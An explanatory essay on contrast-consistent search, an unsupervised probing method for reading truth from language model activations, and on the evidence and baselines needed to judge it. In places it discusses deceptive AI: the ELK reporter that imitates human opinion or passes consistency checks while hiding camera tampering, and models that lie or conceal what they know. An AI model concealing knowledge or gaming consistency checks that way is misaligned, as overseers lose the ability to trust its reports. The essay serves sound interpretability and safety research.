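# What the rise and fall of contrast-consistent search teaches about judging new interpretability methods

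## What contrast-consistent search does and why it raised hopes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for using a language model's internal state to tell whether the model represents a statement as true. It needs no examples that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) and reported that it answered yes-no questions about four percentage points more accurately, on average, than the models did when asked directly. Many AI safety researchers saw it as a first step towards extracting knowledge that no human could check. Within a year, critics had shown that simpler methods did about as well and that CCS could pick up features other than truth. This makes it a useful case for anyone judging new interpretability methods, which aim to work out what goes on inside a neural network.

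### Activations, probes and labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for every token. These numbers are called activations. The activations at the last token of a passage can contain information about the whole passage, such as its language, its topic, whether a film review is positive, and possibly whether a claim in it is true.

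A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers have often found that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in that space. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, used to find such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers ordinarily train a probe by collecting statements, labeling each one true or false, and adjusting the weights until the probabilities match the labels.

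An ordinary probe needs labels, and for some of the most important questions nobody may be able to supply them. Burns and colleagues started from the same difficulty in training language models. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged may make compelling but false claims, and one trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. These problems come from the training objective, so making the model more capable does not by itself remove them.

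Labels used to train a probe have the same weakness. When a model has information that the human labelers lack, the labels record the labelers' opinions, so a probe that fits the labels perfectly may have found the model's representation of what people would say rather than what is true.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model's latent knowledge is what it represents about the world, whether or not its output reflects it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem of getting a model to report this knowledge when humans cannot check the answer. The problem is usually called ELK, and the report's main example has become standard.

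An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some action sequences would produce a good-looking video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the tampering or the replacement somewhere in its network, but extracting that information is difficult.

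An obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions about simple scenes in which people are sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do well at this. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. Their answers on the training scenes are identical, so training gives the translator no advantage. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Their answers differ only when a theft leaves no trace on camera, in which case the translator reports the theft and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

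Christiano and colleagues tried richer sources of labels, such as a person who operates the vault and so knows what was done, or people who use AI assistants to understand more. For each, they found a scenario in which a reporter that imitates a better-informed human still passes. They also considered checking the reporter's answers across many different situations and penalising inconsistent ones. Their counterexample was a reporter that learns to pass whatever consistency checks humans can apply. They suspected that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they called the overall argument "very far from watertight". CCS, a year later, was in effect a bet on a much simpler kind of consistency.

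The report treated ELK as a worst-case problem. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails, and one coherent failure is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely the situation. The test was this strict because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

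The average-case version requires a method that works in practice, on the networks people actually train. Burns and colleagues took up this version, describing ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. Lawrence Chan, in a later review below Burns's companion post, called CCS a variant of "empirical, average-case" ELK, and guessed that linear probes would probably fail in the worst case but might still work in the average one. A single contrived counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, but it is much weaker evidence against an average-case claim, which depends on how often the method fails in realistic conditions.

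### How the method works

In the companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) gave reasons for thinking that a search for truth without labels could succeed. True text tends to be followed by more true text, so a model that predicts text should benefit from representing truth, much as it benefits from representing sentiment. Neural networks often represent useful features in a simple form, sometimes as a direction. Truth is also logically consistent, in that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Burns expected very few other features in a model to have that structure.

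Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind, who later co-wrote a critique of CCS, explained the idea in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan by imagining that you already had a perfect probe for a model's beliefs. Its outputs would obey the laws of probability, so the probability of X would equal one minus the probability of not-X. You might then look for the probe by searching for anything that behaves this way.

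The search starts with a set of yes-no questions without their answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, which consists of the question followed by each of two opposite answers. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. One of the two is true, but neither is labeled as true or false. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" after a film review. The researcher runs both texts through the model without changing its weights and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), by default at the last token of the last layer.

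These two sets of activations differ in at least two ways. One text of each pair is true and the other false, which is the difference CCS is after. But every x⁺ also ends in "Yes" and every x⁻ in "No", and that difference is large and easy to find. A probe that detected the answer word could output 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text. Its probabilities would be perfectly confident and would sum to one in every pair, and it would reveal nothing about cats. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately:

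φ̃(x⁺) = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the per-dimension mean and standard deviation of the activations over all the "Yes" texts, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the same for the "No" texts. After the subtraction, both groups have an average of zero and no longer form two separate clusters. Burns and colleagues found that subtracting the mean was important for CCS to work at all and that the scaling mattered less.

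The step also depends on a reasonable mix of correct answers. If "Yes" were correct for every question, the average difference between the groups would include the difference between true and false as well as the difference between "Yes" and "No", and the subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. Even with balanced labels, subtraction removes only the average effect of the answer word, and Varma told Filan that in practice it is unclear whether only truth remains.

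The probe itself is linear:

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b)

The vector θ holds the weights and b is a constant, the bias. The σ in this formula is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1: large positive numbers come out near 1, large negative ones near 0, and zero gives exactly 0.5. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the method asks for. For CCS the loss is a sum of two terms, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

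consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Together, the two losses push one probability in each pair towards 1 and the other towards 0.

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. Read as estimates that the answer is yes, these are 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They disagree by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01. The smaller of the two outputs is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.04, and the total is 0.05. For its prediction CCS averages the two estimates:

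p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85

Since 0.85 is above 0.5, the prediction is "yes". The table gives the same calculation for some other outputs.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
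| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Both terms are needed. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is useless, but its consistency loss is exactly zero because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one. The confidence loss penalizes this probe by 0.25 per pair. With the confidence loss alone, a probe could use a very large negative bias to output almost 0 for everything, rating both "Yes" and "No" as false. Its confidence loss would be almost zero, but the consistency loss rules this out by adding a penalty of nearly 1. Burns and colleagues also describe the confidence loss as a second rule of logic, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false.

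The 0.5 solution is easier to reach than it may appear. An appendix to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the geometry. A linear probe defines a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the consistency loss favors a boundary with each statement and its negation on opposite sides, at equal distances. In the 0.5 solution, every point lies on the boundary. This happens if the probe's weights shrink to zero or point in a direction along which the training data do not vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common.

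Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested whether the confidence loss does anything besides block this solution. They blocked it by other means, fixing the length of the weight vector and removing the directions without variation, and then trained on the consistency loss alone. On five datasets where full CCS averaged between 87 and 100 per cent accuracy with Llama-2-7b, these probes averaged between 58 and 74 per cent. The confidence loss evidently does more than block the solution, and Schouten and Bloem concluded that it also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary strongly.

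The original confidence loss is also slightly asymmetric. It rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so among probes that give every text the same output, the best one outputs 0.4 rather than 0.5, as the table's fifth row shows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by adding 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to the terms in the minimum.

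Burns and colleagues run the optimisation ten times from random weights and keep the run with the lowest loss. This uses no correct answers, but it also leaves undecided which side of the probe means "true", because a probe for falsehood satisfies CCS as well as a probe for truth. In the example with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each output by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, the last row of the table. The "yes" probability falls from 0.85 to 0.15, which reverses the prediction, yet the loss drops slightly, from 0.05 to 0.02, because of the asymmetry. With the corrected version of the loss, both probes have a loss of 0.02.

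Deciding which side of the probe means "true" is the problem of label orientation. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the correct answers and kept the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to orient the probe without those answers. If two statements land on opposite sides of the probe, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The combined statement therefore lands on the "false" side, provided the model can handle conjunctions.

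### Why an unsupervised method might scale

Chan recalled that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" Burns described the larger ambition in his post, where he asked how an experiment on 2022 models could provide any evidence about models that know more than people do.

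Burns imagined a future model, "GPT-n", that learns to predict news articles from their dates and becomes good at predicting articles from the future. In an important sense it would have a better picture of the world than any human. Human feedback could not make such a model honest. Either it would make only claims that people can assess, leaving much of its knowledge unused, or it would also make claims they cannot assess, and people would sometimes reward false ones. This also limits what researchers can learn from today's experiments, because a method based on human feedback may succeed on the test questions precisely because humans can answer them.

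An unsupervised method does not have this dependence. For both "Are cats mammals?" and a question no living expert can answer, CCS uses two texts, two sets of activations and a loss that contains no answer. Burns argued that for such a method there is "not necessarily any fundamental difference" between human-level and superhuman models. Success on questions people can check would then be some evidence of how well the method works on questions they can't. Burns used "unsupervised" in a strict sense that excluded a pretrained model's raw output because, even though nobody labels the training text, the output is still a prediction of what humans would write.

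Burns saw that the procedure may treat the two kinds of question alike while the model represents them differently. Current models might have only a feature for what a human would say is true. A superhuman model might also have one for what the model itself takes to be true, and CCS could find either. Burns conjectured that only a handful of truth-like features would exist, that a modified CCS could list them all, and that a few more bits of information would identify the right one. Questions that no person can answer might supply those bits, because on them the feature for human opinion should stay near 50 per cent, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident yes or no.

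## Stating what the method claims and what its evidence can show

In the 2022 experiments, CCS answered ordinary yes-no questions, but Burns's hopes for superhuman models went far beyond that. Several claims of increasing strength lie between those results and those hopes, and readers can easily mistake support for a weak claim as support for a strong one. A sensible first step in judging such a method is to write down each claim separately, with a test that it could fail.

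| Claim about CCS | What would test it |
|---|---|
| It classifies yes-no questions well | Comparing its answers with known correct ones |
| It finds one feature shared across tasks | Using one probe, with one orientation, on tasks of different kinds |
| That feature is the model's belief | Comparing the probe with what the model takes to be true, including its mistakes |
| It is the model's belief and not a human's | Questions on which the model and people disagree |
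| It reaches superhuman knowledge | Questions that people cannot answer, with some independent way to check |

Burns and colleagues had direct evidence about accuracy and about a shared feature, but only indirect evidence about belief. They had no evidence that distinguished the model's view from a human's, and none about superhuman knowledge.

### Accuracy on labeled questions

Burns and colleagues took their questions from ten standard datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to choosing the ending of a story. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, in which the model picks the answer it considers more probable without seeing any examples. They also calibrated the zero-shot answers by shifting the threshold until each of the two answers came up half the time. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time and calibrated zero-shot answering 67.2 per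 cent. A probe trained with correct labels, which served as the supervised ceiling, was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

The accuracy of CCS varied widely between models. It reached 82.1 per cent with UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, but only about 62 per cent with RoBERTa and GPT-J. With RoBERTa it scored two points below the model's own calibrated answers. An early reader objected in December 2022 that even the average accuracy meant 29 wrong answers in every hundred, which the reader considered far too many for a question such as whether an AI system is planning to kill people. The same reader doubted that plain zero-shot answering was the right comparison, because telling a model to act as an advanced AI that answers correctly might have raised the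 zero-shot score.

The figures also apply to one form of text, which ends with the answer. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!". On GPT-J's last layer, this made CCS much less accurate, although a probe trained with labels still performed well. The extra words affected CCS less when Roger took the activations from eight layers earlier, and they made no difference with UnifiedQA. "CCS classifies text as true or false" is therefore a broader claim than the original experiments support.

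### One feature across different tasks

A probe that does well on film reviews might rely on something peculiar to them. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including datasets with different answer words. The transferred probe usually did about as well as one trained on the test dataset. Training only on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent, slightly above the 71.2 per cent from training on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues speculated that correct and incorrect answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks like this one.

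They also trained a single probe for each model on all the datasets together. These probes had an average accuracy of 71.5 per cent. Compared with training a separate probe for each dataset, accuracy was two points lower on RoBERTa and almost three points higher on UnifiedQA.

Roger ran a similar test on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. The single probe lost little accuracy, and on UnifiedQA it reached about 92 per cent. Roger concluded that CCS does not simply find a separate odd shortcut in each dataset. The result covers only tasks where the activations clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, but searching for a shared feature makes most sense on those tasks.

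Two details of the original transfer tests make the evidence weaker than it looks. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, so before testing a probe trained on film reviews on news questions, they centred the news questions using the news dataset's average. This requires no labels, but it does require a batch of news questions. They also used the correct answers in each test set to decide which side of the probe counted as true. Suppose a probe puts true statements on its positive side for film reviews and on its negative side for news. With a fixed orientation, it would get the news questions wrong, but under this scoring it would do well on both.

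Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would not count such a probe as having found one representation. Their uniformity standard requires that the activations be read the same way for every topic, and they mention a direction that flips with the topic as an example that fails.

### From a shared feature to a belief

All these accuracy figures compare the probe's answers with the correct ones, but the aim is to find out what the model represents as true. If a model represents sharks as mammals, a perfect probe would answer "yes" to "Are sharks mammals?" and be marked wrong. A probe that answered "no" would be marked correct despite misreading the model. An accuracy of 71 per cent could therefore come from a perfect reading of a model that represents 71 per cent of the answers correctly, or from a poor reading of a model that represents many more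 correctly.

Accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for belief only on questions where we have good reason to think the model knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept accuracy as one of their standards on this basis, but they point out that test questions must have settled answers. On such questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being "true and believed by most Westerners" or being true and easy to verify online. Their coherence standard, which requires beliefs to fit together logically, does not rule out these properties, because they can be about as consistent as truth.

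The early reader described a hypothetical feature unrelated to truth that might also satisfy CCS. It is +1 when a text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", but has the wrong sign in 5 per cent of texts. Its average is 0.9 over the "Yes" texts and −0.9 over the "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages, leaving a value of 0.1 for most "Yes" texts and −0.1 for most "No" texts. The sign still matches the answer word 95 per cent of the time. A probe with a large weight on this feature could produce confident, opposite probabilities for about 90 per cent of the contrast pairs.

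Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work instead of finding such features. High accuracy is evidence that a probe hasn't just found the answer word, because a probe for that word would predict "yes" almost every time and be right on only about half of a balanced set of questions. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, and Burns and colleagues designed CCS for cases where those are missing.

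Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by moving the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Burns and colleagues only read the activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses the feature.

It was also unclear in 2022 whether the models had beliefs at all. Roger concluded that nobody yet knew whether the shared feature corresponded to the model's beliefs. Burns agreed in a reply below the post and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs "in any deep sense".

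There is now better evidence that capable models have something like beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models it could, ranking the outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

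Smolin and Wilder inferred these beliefs from behavior, so their result does not show where a model represents them or whether CCS would find them. It does suggest that researchers could judge a probe better by comparing it with the belief that best explains a model's choices than with the correct answer. But this comparison would be unreliable for a model that hides what it knows.

### When outputs and activations disagree

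Burns and colleagues wanted CCS to work even when a model's output is false. To test this, they began each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that the square root of banana is 42. They hoped the model would imitate the pattern and answer the next question wrongly even if it internally represented the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with this misleading prefix.

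| Model | Zero-shot, without → with | CCS, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

UnifiedQA gave the hoped-for result, as its zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points while CCS improved slightly. But the prefix hardly misled the other models, so they provide little evidence about what CCS does when a model's outputs are false. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose, and CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot answering did on DeBERTa.

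The UnifiedQA result is also hard to interpret. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues reported that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggested that the prefix might reduce accuracy because it is unusual text. They also looked at the words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after a film review. These were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but irrelevant words with it, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers. But a model that responds to a film review with a number seems confused, which makes it a poor test case for a model that represents the correct answer internally but outputs the opposite.

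The result also depended on which activations CCS used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. CCS kept its accuracy on the encoder's activations, but its accuracy on the decoder's fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as large a drop as that of the zero-shot answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that activations further from the output are less tied to what the model outputs. They had chosen the encoder without using labels, by comparing the CCS loss on the two parts.

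A less prominent experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS does more than recover a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and moved the answer word to the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token should reveal little about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for a method based on that output. This was one model and one easy task, but here the activations contained usable information that the output at that point did not.

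Finding more usable information in a model's activations than in its outputs does not imply that the model knows the truth and says something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases in which supervised probes disagreed with the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets. If the models were concealing knowledge, the probe should often be confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. They found many such cases on only one dataset, where the probes also made many errors. On the other two datasets, the probe or the output was uncertain in most disagreements.

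Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched their accuracy. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had trained on many examples of the task and the models on none. When GPT2-XL was trained on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another, and trailed by 1.7 on the third. In a talk on the paper, Casper (2023) mentioned unpublished experiments with a contrast-consistency objective in which the trained model again did better. The four-point advantage of CCS over zero-shot answering therefore does not measure how much correct information the models contained but left out of their answers.

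### Human opinion and superhuman knowledge

Burns acknowledged most of these limits in the companion post, writing that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say. It also did not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions that humans cannot answer, that CCS could recover such knowledge, or that CCS can catch a model that is actively deceiving people. Burns added that the method was not ready for practical use, because it sometimes did no better than chance and seemed less consistent on models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-J.

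Burns attributed the gaps in the evidence about superhuman knowledge and deception partly to a lack of good tests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later provided a test for untruthful output, using models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt.

Even the positive results do not show whether CCS found truth or human opinion. People could answer the questions in the experiments, so a probe for what a well-informed person would say would score as well as a probe for truth. If the models of 2022 represented only human opinion, as Burns guessed, then CCS succeeded by finding the feature it would have to avoid in a superhuman model.

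Burns nevertheless expected a superhuman model to represent truth as well, because this would help it continue a prompt in which questions too hard for any human have correct answers. Burns acknowledged that a model's knowledge might have no connection to language, as with MuZero, a game-playing system with superhuman concepts that it cannot put into words. Assuming that the model does represent truth, Burns's plan for picking it out from the other truth-like features rests on four hypotheses:

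1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It may often be useful to represent whether a statement is true or whether a human would believe it, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would.
2. Researchers can list all of these features. They could run CCS once, then search for another feature that also has a low loss but does not correlate with the first, and so on.
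3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true. Burns expected that one to three bits of information would then be enough to pick it out, which corresponds to between two and eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, seemed manageable.
4. Researchers can obtain those last bits without labels. For example, if one candidate represents what a deceptive AI would say, lying may require the model to keep track of its lies. The activations behind that candidate should then be better at predicting where the two candidates disagree.

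The plan depends on all four hypotheses. The experiments with CCS are evidence mainly for the second, because they show that the method can find one truth-like feature. The early reader doubted the first, arguing that language models are good at playing roles, so a superhuman model might represent hundreds of truth-like features, one for each of many political and philosophical outlooks. These features would conflict in complicated ways, and the majority would not necessarily be right. Roger later found more than 20 orthogonal probes with similar accuracy, though Burns questioned whether they gave meaningfully different answers.

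The paper is less cautious than the post. In the abstract, Burns and colleagues describe their results as a step toward "discovering what language models know, distinct from what they say". One heading states that CCS finds "a task-agnostic representation of truth", but below it they write only that models may have such a representation and that CCS may approximately find it. In the post, Burns usually wrote of "truth-like" features. In a January 2024 review, Chan judged the post substantially more nuanced than the paper and the results somewhat overstated.

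In the paper's limitations section, Burns and colleagues explain that CCS works only if the model can evaluate a statement and actually does so, and that they had not tested it on models that lie. They do not discuss the possibility that CCS finds human opinion instead of the model's belief, though Burns described this in the post as a likely problem for future models.

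## Choosing baselines that a new method has to beat

Even the weakest claim about CCS, that it classifies yes-no questions well, needs a comparison. An accuracy of 71.2 per cent would be impressive if every other method did no better than chance, and disappointing if a slightly better prompt reached 75. The most informative baselines change only one part of the method, so that any difference in accuracy comes from that part. For an unsupervised probe, a researcher can leave the probe untrained, use the model's own answers instead, read a different layer, or add labels.

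The main table of Burns and colleagues gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten datasets and about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
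| CCS, one probe for all datasets | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

Most of CCS's four-point average gain over calibrated answers comes from T5. CCS gained 12.7 points on T5, 5.7 on GPT-J, 2.2 on DeBERTa and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, and lost 2.2 on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points.

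Burns and colleagues calculated a standard error of at most about 0.8 points from the 3,800 different questions in their test sets. The four-point gain is therefore very unlikely to be due to which questions they sampled. But this calculation treats the models and datasets as fixed. The gain ranged from −2.2 to 12.7 points across five models, so it is hard to predict for a sixth.

### Raw and calibrated answers

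A model may favor one answer whatever the question, which lowers the accuracy of its raw answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 50 of 100 questions, but the model answers "yes" to 80. At least 30 of its answers must be wrong, even if it gives every question whose correct answer is "yes" a higher "yes" score than every question whose correct answer is "no".

Calibration removes this preference by making half the answers "yes", which raised the average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. CCS is 8.4 points more accurate than the raw answers, so this simple correction to the model's outputs removes more than half of CCS's apparent advantage.

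Calibration also makes the comparison fairer, because CCS already includes a similar correction. CCS subtracts the mean activation separately for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, which removes any constant preference the probe would otherwise have for one answer. Neither step uses the answer to any individual question, but calibration assumes that half the correct answers are "yes". If "yes" were correct for only one question in a hundred, calibration would force at least 49 wrong answers of those hundred.

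Burns and colleagues also reported that prompt wording affected CCS less than it affected the calibrated zero-shot method. The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. However, CCS learned one probe from all the wordings of a dataset, while the zero-shot method used one wording at a time. Averaging the model's zero-shot answers over the same wordings would have been a more comparable baseline.

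### The models where CCS lost

CCS did worse than calibrated answers on two models, T0 and RoBERTa. T0's training had included some of the test questions, so its 90.5 per cent is not really a zero-shot result, and Burns and colleagues had good reason to leave the model out of the average. Including it, however, would reduce the average gain from 4.0 points to 1.2. The abstract describes the four-point gain as a result "across 6 models", although the average covers only five.

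A supervised probe reached 90.5 per cent accuracy on T0's activations, so a linear probe could extract the answers from them, but CCS reached only 77.6 per cent. Training one CCS probe on all the datasets together raised this to 84.8 per cent, which was below even the accuracy of T0's raw answers.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa need a different kind of baseline because they were trained to fill in missing words and cannot easily answer a prompt directly. Burns and colleagues first trained both models further on MNLI, a labeled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then scored each answer by the probability that it follows from the text minus the probability that it contradicts the text. These "zero-shot" answers therefore benefited from human labels on a related task, but so did CCS, which read activations from the same retrained models. On RoBERTa, CCS scored 2.0 points higher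 than the raw zero-shot answers but 2.2 points lower than the calibrated ones, so whether it helped depends on the choice of baseline.

### The supervised ceiling

For the supervised probe, Burns and colleagues joined the activations of both halves of each contrast pair and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict the correct answers. Its accuracy shows how well a linear probe can do on these activations when it has labels. If this accuracy is low, an unsupervised probe has little to find, so a poor result isn't evidence against its training method. If it is high and the unsupervised probe does badly, the training method failed to find information that the activations contain.

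On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the calibrated answers and the supervised probe, or 4.0 of 16.5 points. On T5 it closed about half. T5 also had the largest gap, with the calibrated answers at 58.8 per cent and the supervised probe at 84.6 per cent.

The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because T0's own calibrated answers were as accurate as the supervised probe, and more training examples might have produced a better probe. Researchers also need to measure the ceiling on questions the probe has not seen, because with thousands of activations per text, logistic regression can fit a small training set almost perfectly even when the labels are random. Farquhar and colleagues reported the accuracy of their supervised probes on the training data, which can make the ceiling look higher than it is.

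### Label orientation and the true level of chance

A probe that guesses should be right half the time on balanced questions. CCS can arrive at either of two opposite labelings, depending on the probe's random starting weights (*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, 2024), and Burns and colleagues kept whichever was more accurate. This raises a guessing probe's score slightly above 50 per cent. A probe that gets 30 per cent right scores 70, and no probe can score below 50. Burns and colleagues did not flip the zero-shot answers in this way, so those could score below 50.

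The size of this advantage is easy to calculate for independent guesses. Most of the test sets had 400 questions. The number of correct guesses then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the better labeling turns every shortfall below 50 per cent into an equal excess above it. The average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected score is therefore

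50% + 0.8 × 2.5% ≈ 52%

Choosing a probe's orientation after seeing the answers adds only about two points to the score of pure guessing. If the probe is clearly better than chance, this choice adds almost nothing to the score it would get with the correct orientation, because the higher-scoring orientation is nearly always the correct one.

In practice, however, someone has to decide which side of the probe means "true". If they choose wrong, a probe with 71.2 per cent accuracy is right only 28.8 per cent of the time. If they used a single labeled question to choose, the expected accuracy would be 0.712² + 0.288², or about 59 per cent. A majority vote over eleven labeled questions would pick the right side about 93 per cent of the time. A few labels are therefore enough for questions that people can answer. For questions they can't, the user would have to choose a side using easier questions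 and hope that it still means "true" on the harder ones.

Burns and colleagues proposed a label-free method based on conjunctions but did not use it in their evaluations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) put the idea into practice in a workshop paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, to make CCS fully unsupervised. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) kept the original rule of taking whichever labeling was more accurate on each test set.

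Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still used a version of this rule in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, more than three years after CCS appeared. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and gave each fully unsupervised probe whichever orientation had the higher AUROC. That is acceptable for comparing such probes with one another, but it gives them a small advantage over prompting, whose orientation is fixed in advance.

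### Random probes

A random probe uses the same contrast pairs, normalisation and scoring rule as CCS, but its weights are random instead of trained, so the difference between its accuracy and that of CCS measures what minimising the CCS loss contributes. Burns and colleagues did not include this baseline. Roger added it in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* by scoring CCS probes straight after their random initialisation. On some easy datasets, these untrained probes averaged about 75 per cent accuracy.

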